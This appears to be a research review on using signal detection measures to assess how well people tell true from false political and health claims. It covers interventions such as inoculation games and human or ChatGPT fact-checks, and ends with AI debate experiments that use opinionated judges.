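A base rate learned from ordinary news also no longer applies when someone chooses claims with the judge in mind. Even if Maya is right that most of the congenial claims she comes across are true, an opponent could show her only falsehoods that suit her side, and the base rate of truth among those claims would be zero.

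## When do the measures themselves mislead?

Raw discernment scores mislead whenever people apply different thresholds to the claims being compared, as partisans nearly always do. The signal detection indices, d′ and c, avoid that problem but have others. If plausibility varies more among true claims than false ones, or less, d′ changes with the threshold. A lower c can mean either that a person set a lower standard or that they found the claims more convincing. Small sets of claims, pooled answers and the names of news outlets can distort both indices.

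### Raw scores depend on the threshold

A raw discernment score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. When people give ratings, it is the mean rating of true claims minus the mean rating of false ones. The table shows three judges who all have a d′ of 1 and differ only in their thresholds.

| Threshold (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | .93 | .69 | .24 |
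| 0 (neutral) | .69 | .31 | .38 |
| 1 (strict) | .31 | .07 | .24 |

The lenient and strict judges seem much less discerning than the neutral one, though all three tell true from false equally well. When a judge accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing, the acceptance rates for true and false claims can't differ much. The raw score, which is the difference between those rates, would be the same at every threshold only if the ROC curve were a straight line parallel to the diagonal, but in the standard model the curve bends.

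Partisan acceptance bias can therefore be mistaken for a difference in discernment. In the 80-headline political study, the average thresholds were about 0.05 for congenial headlines and 0.71 for uncongenial ones. If d′ was 0.52 for both, the raw scores would be .21 and .16, and a researcher might report that people's discernment is over a quarter better for congenial headlines. The error favours congenial claims here because participants were strict overall, which put their congenial threshold nearer to neutral. Among very trusting people, it would favour uncongenial claims.

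Psychologists who study reasoning ran into this problem with belief bias. When people judge whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises, they accept believable conclusions more readily, whether or not the logic holds. *The neural correlates of belief bias* explains that the usual analysis of these answers was inappropriate, and that a signal detection analysis suggested people set a more lenient threshold for accepting believable conclusions. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, including Pennycook (2018), write that this finding called every existing theory of belief bias into question. Those theories explained differences in how well people tell valid from invalid arguments, and the measure might have produced those differences. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, also favour the threshold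 explanation. Believability may still affect reasoning itself in some conditions, such as when able people have unlimited time for complex problems.

Counting correct answers has the same weakness as the raw score. The Psychonomic Society's *The replicated-misinterpretation crisis* discusses a study of American child-welfare agencies that covered nearly 12,000 case records. Referrals for maltreatment were less accurate for Black children than for White children when measured by percentage correct, but when measured by d′ they were either more accurate for Black children or only slightly less so. Repeating such a study with the same measure doesn't help.

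### The case for difference scores

Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, nevertheless recommend the raw difference score as the main outcome for most studies of interventions. They were mainly arguing against experiments that show people only false claims, where an intervention that made people distrust everything would look like a success. They reason that society should want people's beliefs to be as accurate as possible, and a difference score rewards belief in true claims as well as disbelief in false ones.

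This is a good defence for yes-or-no answers. When half the claims are true, the raw score simply restates the percentage of correct answers. The neutral judge in the table is right 69% of the time and the strict one 62%. That difference matters if the aim is to reduce mistaken beliefs, even though the strict judge discerns just as well.

The raw score weights accepting a true claim and rejecting a false one equally, as Guay and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that researchers could give true claims more weight because true news is far more common, provided they fix the weights before collecting data. The choice of weights can change which judge ranks higher. The neutral judge has the higher raw score, but if nine out of ten claims were true, the lenient judge would be right 87% of the time and the neutral judge only 69%.

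Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, reject these scores, and their case is strongest for rating scales. When Higham moved from Canada to Britain, he had to lower his average mark for student essays from about 70% to about 62%, but his opinion of which essays were good did not change. People who rate headlines also have to decide how to turn an impression into a number.

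Higham and colleagues modelled a judge with a d′ of 1 who uses six cutoffs to rate claims from 1 to 7. The difference between the mean ratings of true and false claims equals the sum of the raw scores at the six cutoffs. If the judge spreads the cutoffs widely, most of them fall where the raw score is small, and the total is 0.997. If the judge answers mostly 1 or 7, the cutoffs crowd near the middle, where each adds almost .38, and the total is 2.180. Strict cutoffs give a total of 1.184. The area under the ROC curve varies by only 0.019 across the three arrangements.

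A habit of giving extreme answers can double the difference score without changing which claims people find more plausible. Guay and colleagues' argument about accurate beliefs justifies counting the higher score as an improvement only if the extra confidence is itself worth having.

They also recommend looking at true and false claims separately. This helps, but it can't establish whether discernment changed. If the lenient judge in the table becomes neutral, acceptance of false claims falls by 38 percentage points and acceptance of true ones by only 24. That looks like better discernment, but only the judge's threshold has changed. Higham and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on a game meant to help players resist fake news. Altay and Pfänder, in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation*, likewise object that simple difference scores mix discernment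 with response bias.

The raw score is a reasonable measure of how well people judge a particular set of claims, at least when they answer yes or no. A researcher who wants to know whether partisanship impairs discernment needs d′ or the area under the curve instead.

### When true claims vary more than false ones

The index d′ is independent of the threshold only if the true and false curves are equally wide. The true curve may be wider, because true headlines can include both familiar events and astonishing ones, while people who invent headlines usually want them to sound believable.

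In this example, the false curve has a standard deviation of 1, and the true curve has a standard deviation of 1.25 and a centre one unit higher. The table shows how one person would judge claims at three thresholds, measured from the centre of the false curve.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | .88 | .69 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | .66 | .31 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | .34 | .07 | 1.10 |

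The person's impressions of the claims stay the same, but d′ rises by more than half as the threshold rises. If the false curve were the wider one, d′ would fall instead.

Unequal curve widths matter for the central finding that discernment is similar for congenial and uncongenial claims. If the true curve were 25% wider than the false one, the bias of 0.80 in the fourth experiment by Gawronski, Ng and Luke would by itself make d′ about 0.18 lower for congenial headlines. The experiment found almost no difference in d′, so under that assumption participants must have been about 0.2 better at judging congenial headlines. If the false curve were wider instead, the same result would mean they were worse at judging them.

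Researchers can tell which of these is right only from ratings, using the slope of the ROC curve on z-score axes. They can then use the area under the curve, or an index called d_a, which divides the distance between the two centres by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. In the example, d_a is 0.88 at every threshold. Batailler and colleagues mention such alternatives, but these measures require more data from each person than many headline studies collect.

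### What a change in c can't show

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with tails pointing outwards looks longer than the same line with tails pointing inwards. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) simulated ten observers who each judged 1,000 lines as long or short. The lines were 5 or 7 centimetres long, and the tails changed how long they looked, but the observers always used a cutoff of 6 centimetres. The illusion changed c but not d′. When Witt and colleagues ran the simulation again with a moving cutoff and no illusion, they got similar values of c and d′.

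The measure c is the distance between the cutoff and the midpoint of the two curves, so it can change because a person moves the cutoff or because both curves move while the cutoff stays put. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* likewise notes that in vision experiments, researchers can locate the cutoff only relative to people's internal impressions unless they can measure those impressions directly.

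A gap in c for political claims could likewise arise because people hold congenial claims to a lower standard or because those claims look truer to them. "Bias" is a fair name for the pattern if it doesn't imply a deliberate strategy. In their 2026 review, Gawronski and colleagues describe myside bias as a tendency to accept information that agrees with one's views, which fits both explanations.

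The difference would matter to anyone trying to reduce the bias. People who knowingly apply two standards could stop when asked, but people to whom congenial claims look truer would have to compensate by deliberately judging those claims more strictly. Someone who knows about the illusion might similarly subtract a little from the apparent length of every line with outward tails.

Witt and colleagues make an exception for manipulations that move only one of the curves, as in a hearing test where some trials contain no sound. They say the effect on perception then appears in d′, and c reflects only the cutoff. That is true if the cutoff is measured from the curve that stays still, but they and most misinformation researchers measure c from the midpoint between the curves. Suppose a woman has heard more of her own party's true stories, so true congenial claims seem 0.4 standard deviations more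 plausible to her, while false ones seem no different. Her d′ for congenial claims rises by 0.4, but her c also falls by 0.2 because the midpoint has moved. Part of a measured partisan bias could therefore be knowledge. Comparing only false-alarm rates would avoid this error, since her knowledge of true stories does not affect them.

Witt and colleagues suggest investigating the cause of a shift in c with experiments that leave less room for answering strategies, indirect measures such as people's actions, and brain imaging. Paying people for correct answers is one attempt to limit answering strategies, but it may also make them read more carefully, so it doesn't cleanly separate standards from impressions.

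### Few claims and pooled answers

One person's scores are very rough when they come from 15 claims per group, as in the experiments by Gawronski and colleagues. Suppose someone would accept 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones in the long run, whichever side the claims favour. Their d′ is 0.51, but an estimate from one group has a standard error of about 0.46 from chance alone. The standard error of their bias score is about 0.33.

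These errors largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of people, but they push correlations towards zero. The weak correlations between discernment and bias in those experiments are therefore less convincing evidence that the two are unrelated than they appear. The errors also exaggerate how much people differ. In the 80-headline study, they would account for a little under a fifth of the variance in bias scores.

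Very small sets also cap d′, because rates of 0 and 1 have to be corrected. With four claims per group and the usual correction, even a perfect judge scores only 2.30. Giving each person more claims is the best remedy for all of these problems. A mixed-effects regression also helps, because it estimates the differences between people separately from the noise.

A researcher with few answers from each person might be tempted to pool everyone's answers and calculate a single hit rate and false-alarm rate. This lowers the estimated d′ whenever people have different thresholds. Pool the strict and lenient judges from the first table, and their combined rates are .62 and .38. These give a d′ of 0.62, although each judge's d′ is 1. If thresholds follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and everyone has the same discernment, the pooled estimate is

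pooled d′ = d′ / √(1 + s²)

When responses are pooled across people, differences between their thresholds have the same effect as extra noise in the plausibility of the claims. In the 80-headline study, the standard deviation of people's overall thresholds (s) was 0.50, which would make the pooled estimates of d′ and partisan bias about 11% too small. Training that only made people's thresholds more alike would raise the pooled d′, so pooling can show an improvement in discernment when there was none.

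Calculating d′ for each person before averaging avoids this error if each person judges enough claims. With too few claims, a multilevel model can estimate individual thresholds while drawing on everyone's data. Trippas and colleagues took this approach when they combined ROC data from many experiments on reasoning.

### Claims are a sample too

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about political claims in general, but participants see only a few dozen. If the analysis treats those claims as fixed, it accounts for sampling variation in participants but not in claims. Estimates can then be too high or too low, and the reported uncertainty is too small.

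Suppose believability has a standard deviation of 0.5 among true headlines and also among false ones. With 30 headlines of each kind, the choice of headlines alone gives d′ a standard error of about 0.13. Recruiting more participants would not reduce this error. This is why Clemm von Hohenberg could make a significant party difference appear or disappear by choosing different subsets of 24 headlines.

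The choice of headlines affects measured partisan bias less than measured discernment, provided the study includes both parties. A pro-Democrat headline is congenial for Democrats and uncongenial for Republicans, so if it is unusually believable, it raises acceptance on both sides of the comparison. But d′ compares responses to true headlines with responses to different, false ones, so an unusually believable headline raises acceptance on only one side. Measured bias still depends on how many divisive headlines the researcher picks, because some headlines divide the parties more than others.

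Guay and colleagues note that researchers who calculate difference scores typically use standard errors that allow for correlation between answers from the same person and between answers about the same headline. A mixed-effects model with terms for individual headlines serves a similar purpose. Both methods estimate uncertainty more accurately, but researchers need more headlines to reduce it.

Neither method corrects for a selection rule that favours unusual claims. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford raises this concern about 33 experiments from one extended research group. He argues that if they all used false items with unrealistic giveaways, they should not count as 33 times the evidence of one contrary study. Such giveaways would raise estimates of discernment in every experiment. Independent teams choosing claims by different rules would be a better check than more experiments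 of the same kind.

### Reputable labels on true claims

Fake-news experiments usually label true headlines with the names of mainstream outlets and false headlines with the names of dubious outlets, which raises d′. A person who never reads the headlines, but accepts 80% of those from mainstream outlets and 30% of those from unfamiliar ones, would have a hit rate of .80 and a false-alarm rate of .30. This gives a d′ of 1.37, which is higher than that of most people who judge headlines without labels.

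Now suppose each kind of outlet carries equal numbers of true and false headlines. The man behaves as before, but his d′ is 0. His trust in mainstream outlets now appears as a difference in thresholds, with a c of −0.84 for mainstream headlines and 0.52 for the others. Batailler and colleagues warn against mistaking accuracy that comes from a useful source cue for an ability to judge content.

Source labels can also inflate measured partisan bias. Democrats may trust CNN more than Fox News, and Republicans the reverse. If congenial headlines also tend to come from congenial outlets, the gap in c combines a preference for the claim with trust in its publisher.

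The simplest remedy is to remove the source labels, as Gawronski and colleagues did. A more informative one is to show each claim under different outlets to different people, which lets researchers estimate the effects of content and source separately. But a study without labels will underestimate how well people do outside the laboratory, where readers who check a story's source will often avoid a falsehood. It may still be a fair test for the large share of misinformation that, as Gawronski and colleagues point out, comes from sources that don't present themselves as news outlets.

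## What improves discernment, and what reduces the bias?

Time to think improves discernment a little, and fact-checks written by people improve it more. Partisan acceptance bias seems harder to reduce, and researchers have tried less often. Debate is also an intervention on a judge, so experiments with these other interventions give some idea of what debate might change.

An intervention can look successful for different reasons. Maya, the invented judge with a d′ of 0.78 and a bias of 0.62, accepts 40 of 100 congenial falsehoods. Suppose a training course reduces that number to 30. The course might have improved her discernment, raised both her thresholds equally, or narrowed the gap between them. The table shows how many headlines out of 100 she would accept in each case.

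| | Congenial falsehoods | Congenial truths | Uncongenial falsehoods | Uncongenial truths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 40 | 70 | 19 | 46 |
| Better discernment | 30 | 79 | 13 | 57 |
| Higher thresholds | 30 | 60 | 13 | 36 |
| Less bias | 30 | 60 | 27 | 57 |

Maya's errors on all 400 headlines would fall from 143 to 107 if her discernment improved, but only to 140 if her bias shrank, and they would increase to 147 if both thresholds rose. A study that tested her only on false headlines that suit her politics would report the same success in all three cases.

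Gawronski, Nahon and Ng therefore propose that researchers first check whether an intervention makes people accept fewer falsehoods, then find out whether it changed discernment, the overall threshold or the bias. This requires congenial and uncongenial examples of both true and false claims, as in Maya's table. In their view, an intervention should never reduce discernment, but it doesn't have to increase it. Where bias is the main problem, reducing it is enough. They also advise researchers to identify the problem before designing a remedy.

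### Time to think

People who score well on reflection tests are better at telling true claims from false ones, but this may be because they read more fact-checks and so know more. In that case, asking someone to stop and think about a headline would not help. Gawronski and colleagues tested whether it does in their second experiment, in which 730 Democrats and Republicans read headlines without sources. Half had seven seconds to give their first reaction to each headline, while the other half were told to read carefully and could take as long as they liked.

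Among participants who judged truth, those with time to think had slightly better discernment, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Because extra time was assigned at random, this improvement came from thinking at the time and not from prior knowledge. Partisan acceptance bias did not change reliably, but judging from the test statistics, the data still allow a change of up to about 30%, so this is limited evidence of no effect. Among participants who decided what to share, the result for discernment was inconclusive. Similarly, hurrying people in the time-pressure experiment described earlier reduced their discernment but did not change their bias.

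Distraction, unlike hurry, did little or no harm to discernment in one study. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, asked 634 people at Chilean universities to judge COVID-19 headlines, half of them while holding a five-digit number in memory. The average d′ was 2.76 with the number and 2.78 without it, and c hardly changed either.

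These headlines were too easy for the comparison to show much. Each participant judged eight true and eight false headlines in each condition, so the highest possible d′, with the usual correction for perfect scores, was 3.07, and participants scored close to that. Puebla and colleagues acknowledge that ceiling effects may have hidden any harm from distraction.

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

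Inoculation training, named after vaccines, shows people weakened examples of misinformation techniques and explains why they mislead, in the hope that people will resist real misinformation later. The best-known version is a browser game called Bad News. Early studies found that people trusted false posts less after playing it, and many readers concluded that the game had taught players to spot misinformation.

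Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, using ROC curves. Where the true and false items were comparable, players became more inclined to call everything false but no better at telling true from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this could do more harm than good, because disbelieving a truth can be worse than believing a falsehood. They consider the belief that 5G towers cause COVID-19 comparatively harmless, whereas someone who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may go unvaccinated.

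The early studies could easily have missed such an effect. In one from 2020, participants rated 18 false posts and only three true ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated that study with 24 false posts and eight true ones. Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada each ran their own version. About half of the 353 participants played Tetris instead of Bad News.

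All four teams confirmed the original finding that Bad News lowers belief in false posts. But belief in true posts fell nearly as much, by 0.51 standard deviations compared with 0.58 for false posts. The area under the ROC curve did not change, and the evidence was about eight to one for no effect on discrimination over some effect. These signal detection analyses were exploratory, and eight true posts per person is still few. One of the four teams found a slightly larger drop for false posts than for true ones.

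A much larger analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total. Games and short videos both made people better at distinguishing reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall.

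The choice of measure explains why the 2023 reanalysis disagreed with the early studies, which had looked mainly at false posts. It doesn't explain why the two reanalyses disagree, since both separated discrimination from response bias. The amount of data may matter, because a small improvement could go unnoticed in five studies and still be clear in 33. The statistical methods also differed. Simchon and colleagues fitted a single hierarchical model to all the experiments, so data from each one helped estimate the effects in the others. The use of videos can't explain the whole disagreement, because the larger analysis found an improvement with games too.

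The items people judged may matter more. The negative result in 2023 applied to comparable true and false items. If a study's false items use the techniques that a game teaches, players can improve by looking for those techniques, but that skill would help little against a plainly worded falsehood. Stafford has a similar worry about these 33 experiments from one research group. He also points to a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data and again found more scepticism without better discrimination.

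On average, inoculation probably improves discrimination on the kind of material its developers use. It is still in doubt whether the improvement carries over to claims chosen by other people, and the independent results are discouraging.

The dispute also does not address partisan bias. As Gawronski, Nahon and Ng point out, the studies in the 2023 reanalysis did not vary whether claims fitted participants' beliefs, so the games could even have increased the bias if players became more suspicious mostly of claims they already disliked.

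Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024), in *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups*, addressed the question more directly by testing misinformation from publishers on the reader's own political side. People became less susceptible to it after playing the game. But as Maya's table shows, any of the three changes would produce this fall in belief in congenial falsehoods.

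Feedback may help where general warnings about manipulation do not. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added practice with feedback to inoculation games, partly because of the concern that the games lower trust in real news, and players' discernment improved. Feedback on wrong answers can show players that they have been too suspicious as well as too trusting.

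### Fact-checks from a language model and from partisans

A fact-check gives people information about a particular claim. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared fact-checks by people with those by ChatGPT 3.5. Their 2,159 American participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true, with equal numbers favourable to each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

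ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled three true and four false, and gave uncertain verdicts on the other 13. When participants had to read these verdicts, their raw discernment score for belief fell by 4.5 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. Fact-checks by people raised the score by 18 points. Nearly all of that gain came from greater belief in true headlines, while belief in false ones hardly changed. That pattern does mean better discrimination, although raw scores can mislead when people's thresholds for belief shift.

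Participants believed true headlines 13 points less often when ChatGPT had called them false. They also believed false headlines 9 points more often when it said it was unsure, perhaps because they took uncertainty as a sign that a headline might be true.

Participants could have made much better use of ChatGPT's verdicts. Someone who rejected every headline it called false and accepted all the others would have been right about 34 of the 40, with a d′ of 2.1. But participants had no way of knowing that "unsure" nearly always meant the headline was true. Informative advice may therefore not help people who don't know how to interpret it.

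ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date, was often unsure because it had no information about the event. A current system that can search the news should have this problem much less often. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how vague or mistaken verdicts affect people than of how current systems would perform. DeVerna and colleagues found minimal evidence that the effects depended on whether headlines suited the participant's party, which suggests that the fact-checks barely changed partisan bias.

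*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ignore a fact-checker from the other political side. In the study, 216 American liberals and conservatives rated the accuracy of six real and six fake headlines on a scale from 1 to 7. One group saw warnings on the fake headlines from a fact-checker that the researchers had described as leaning liberal, a second group saw the same warnings from one described as leaning conservative, and a third group saw no warnings.

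| Average accuracy rating | No warnings | Warnings from own side | Warnings from other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, congenial | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Fake, uncongenial | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |
| Real, congenial | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.36 |
| Real, uncongenial | 3.86 | 4.19 | 3.74 |

Participants largely accepted warnings that congenial headlines were fake, even when the warnings came from the other side's fact-checker. The partisan gap shrank because ratings of these fake headlines fell the most. Averaged over real and fake headlines, participants who saw no warnings rated congenial headlines 1.70 points above uncongenial ones. The gap was 0.81 points with warnings from a participant's own side and 1.31 points with warnings from the other side.

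Only fake headlines carried warnings, so participants could tell which headlines were fake, and this apparent large reduction in bias may not mean that they had become more even-handed. Participants also already rated uncongenial fake headlines near the bottom of the scale, which left those ratings less room to fall. The real headlines are a better test because they had no labels. For them, the gap was 1.53 without warnings and 1.03 or 1.62 with them, and these differences were not statistically significant. The warnings corrected particular false beliefs, but there is little sign that they changed how people judge unlabelled claims.

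### Attempts to reduce the bias

Researchers have typically evaluated interventions on discernment alone, according to the slides for *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*. The third experiment by Gawronski and colleagues is an exception, because it tested whether people's feelings about themselves affect the bias. In it, 751 Democrats and Republicans ranked 11 values and qualities, such as a sense of humour or relationships with friends and family. Half then wrote about why their top choice mattered to them (self-affirmation), and half about a time they had failed to live up to it (self-threat).

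The two explanations of the bias discussed earlier lead to opposite predictions about affirmation. Affirmation should reduce the bias if the bias protects people's self-image, but increase it if the bias comes from firm beliefs, because affirmation would make people more confident.

The exercise left affirmed participants more confident in their views than threatened ones (4.17 compared with 3.88 on a five-point scale) and feeling better about themselves (3.75 compared with 3.34). But the two groups were about equally biased, and their overall discernment did not differ reliably either. Judging from the test statistics, any real difference in bias was probably less than a fifth of the average bias.

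The exercise may have had two opposing effects on bias that cancelled out. Among participants who judged truth, those who were more confident in their views were more biased (standardised coefficient .168). Those who felt better about themselves were perhaps slightly less biased (−.111), though this could be chance. If both links were causal, the exercise would have raised bias by about 0.06 standard deviations through confidence and lowered it by about 0.05 through better feelings. Either effect alone would have made very little difference.

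Other results also link confidence to bias. In the first experiment, people who thought they were good at recognising made-up news had better discernment (a correlation of .27) but were also more biased (.25). Choosing judges for their confidence might therefore bring more of both. Puebla and colleagues describe confidence in one's beliefs as the only robust predictor so far of the corresponding bias about COVID-19 vaccines.

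None of this shows that lowering people's confidence would reduce their bias. Confidence in their beliefs may lead people to dismiss claims that conflict with their views, but dismissing those claims also leaves them with fewer reasons to doubt themselves. Gawronski and colleagues found no reliable link between confidence and bias in decisions about sharing.

Their fourth experiment produced the largest drop in bias. In it, 569 Democrats and Republicans said whether they would share each headline, and about half first had to say whether it was true. The researchers had predicted that this prompt would improve discernment but leave the bias unchanged.

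| Sharing decisions | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| d′, congenial | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| d′, uncongenial | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| c, congenial | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| c, uncongenial | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Partisan acceptance bias | 0.88 | 0.48 |

Discernment rose slightly but stayed close to zero, even though participants had judged each headline's truth moments before. The bias fell by nearly half, because the prompt raised the sharing threshold more for congenial headlines than for uncongenial ones. A person with these average scores would share fewer congenial false headlines (14% instead of 37%), but also fewer congenial true ones (18% instead of 39%).

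At least some of this drop may come from how the researchers calculated c. With 15 headlines of each kind and the usual correction, someone who shares nothing gets the maximum c of 1.83 for both congenial and uncongenial headlines, and so a bias of zero. The prompt raised the congenial threshold by 0.70. The same rise would have taken the average uncongenial threshold to about 1.88, above that maximum. So the measured bias would have shrunk even if the prompt had made people equally more reluctant to share both kinds of headline.

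The prompt also left a large bias in which claims the same participants called true (the 0.80 reported earlier). An intervention like this might reduce the spread of false claims that suit people's politics, but it would be of little use to someone who needs claims judged correctly.

The best evidence that partisan bias in truth judgments can be reduced comes from the payment experiments described earlier. Payment narrowed the partisan gap by a fifth to a third, though it may have changed only what people were willing to say.

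## What have debate experiments with opinionated judges measured so far?

Debate experiments with opinionated judges have measured how often judges are right before and after a debate, how often they change their answers, and how confident they are. The two main experiments with human judges did not report d′ and c separately for congenial and uncongenial claims, so neither shows directly whether debate improves discernment or reduces acceptance bias. Rough estimates from their published figures suggest that debate mainly improves discernment and leaves much of the bias in place.

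### Experiments with neutral judges

The first experiments tested whether debate helps judges who have no prior opinion. Carro and colleagues describe the early results as mixed. Short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions when they could not see the full text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues showed that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in a similar setting, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that year that when no text was hidden, AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered directly.

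All of this work compared percentages of correct answers, which was reasonable for judges who had no side.

### COVID-19 sceptics as judges

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong views, and surveyed 650 Americans about it to find 34 mainstream and 34 sceptical judges. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge read a claim, called it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds of argument with either one consultant or two debaters, all played by the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The AI systems could quote from both reliable and unreliable websites, but the judges saw only the arguments. There were 448 sessions with a consultant and 448 with debaters.

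| | Correct before | Correct after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

The Brier score measures how well confidence matches accuracy. It is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored worse than that after consultancy and slightly better after debate.

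Debate's final advantage over consultancy was 10 percentage points for COVID-19 claims. Rahman and colleagues report a range of 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate change claims, which suggests an advantage of only about 4 points for climate claims.

On COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, and the figure for sceptics was not statistically significant. The evidence that debate helps mainstream judges more is weak. In a regression that allowed for differences between judges, the extra benefit to mainstream judges had an odds ratio of 1.55 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74), where 1 would mean no extra benefit. Part of the apparent difference also arose because mainstream judges' odds of a correct answer in consultancy were about 30% lower than the sceptics'. After debate, the two groups were about equally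 accurate.

The comparison between protocols has a weakness too. All 68 judges took part in consultancy first, so those who went on to debate had more practice. The researchers picked 51 of the 68 for debate, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges were hardly more accurate before hearing any arguments, but thoughtful people may gain more from an exchange of arguments, so some of the 10 points may reflect who the judges were.

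### What the changed answers show

To calculate partisan acceptance bias, a researcher needs to know which camp each claim suits. This is obvious for the claim that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients, but much less obvious for the claim that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. Rahman and colleagues did not report results by the camp a claim suited, but they reported how often judges kept or changed their first answers. A researcher can therefore use a substitute measure that counts a position as congenial if it matches the judge's own first answer.

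In consultancy, a judge's decision can count as a hit if the judge accepts the position of a consultant who is right, and as a false alarm if the consultant is wrong. The paper does not calculate d′ or c, so the values below come from applying the formulas to its percentages, pooled over all judges and claims.

| Consultant's position | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
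| Matches the judge's first answer | 90% | 81% | 0.38 | −1.07 |
| Conflicts with it | 75% | 51% | 0.65 | −0.34 |

The gap between the two thresholds is 0.73, about the size of the partisan bias in headline studies. Judges were somewhat worse at telling right consultants from wrong ones when the consultant agreed with them, though with so few sessions this difference could easily be due to chance.

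These judges were too easily persuaded, although a gap this large suggests stubbornness. Their first answers were right 61% of the time, and the consultants were right half the time, so when a consultant disagreed with a judge, the consultant was wrong in about 61% of cases. For these disagreements, the formula for the best threshold gives a strict c of about 0.7, but the judges' threshold was −0.34. They ended up right about 59% of the time, slightly less often than if they had ignored the consultant. When the consultant agreed with them, the best threshold was about −1.2, close to the one they used.

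The judges may not have known that the consultants were wrong so often, and most AI systems people use deserve more trust than these consultants did. Even so, judges in consultancy seem to have erred mainly by deferring to the AI system rather than by sticking to their prior opinions.

A debate has no single adviser to accept or reject, so it needs a different calculation. This one counts keeping a correct first answer as a hit and keeping a wrong one as a false alarm. The table gives this calculation for the mainstream judges, who showed the larger advantage from debate.

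| | Correct first answers kept | Wrong first answers kept | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 87% | 57% | 0.94 | −0.64 |
| Consultancy | 64% | 58% | 0.16 | −0.28 |

Mainstream judges corrected 43% of their mistakes with debate and 42% with consultancy. Nearly all of debate's advantage came from judges keeping more of their correct answers. Debate made them better at knowing when to keep an answer, and the lower c indicates that it also made them less ready to change their answers overall.

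The design of consultancy explains part of this. Consultants are wrong half the time, so a judge who always followed them would keep half of the correct answers they started with and half of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0. In a debate, by contrast, one side always defends the correct answer.

However, these figures show judges' attachment to an answer they gave a few minutes earlier, which may have little to do with their worldview or politics. A sceptic's first answer may differ from what most sceptics believe, and many claims don't divide people into camps. Judges also probably start out right more often on easy claims, where the honest debater has better material, so some of the d′ of 0.94 may reflect the difficulty of the claims more than the judges.

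### General beliefs about unfamiliar technology

The experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closer to measuring partisan acceptance bias, because the researchers built their statements to fit or conflict with a judge's general belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said whether they believed, for example, that anyone had ever developed a working supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, or that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

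The true statement was congenial to judges who began with the true general belief because it fit that belief, and the false statement was congenial to the other judges for the same reason. Comparing the two groups shows how often judges chose the congenial statement when it was true and when it was false.

Since judges were comparing two statements instead of judging one, the formulas need a small change. The difference between two plausibilities varies more than a single plausibility does, by a factor of √2. If H is the share who chose the congenial statement when it was true, and FA the share who chose it when it was false, then

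d′ = [z(H) − z(FA)] / √2

bias = [z(H) + z(FA)] / √2

These give discernment and bias on the same scale as the headline studies. The table applies them to the published percentages. The debate rows combine the 92 people who judged alone with 232 others who answered after reading the debate but before discussing it with anyone.

| | H | FA | d′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate (324 judges) | 65% | 72% | −0.15 | 0.68 |
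| After debate | 70% | 56% | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Before consultancy (80 judges) | 60% | 63% | −0.04 | 0.41 |
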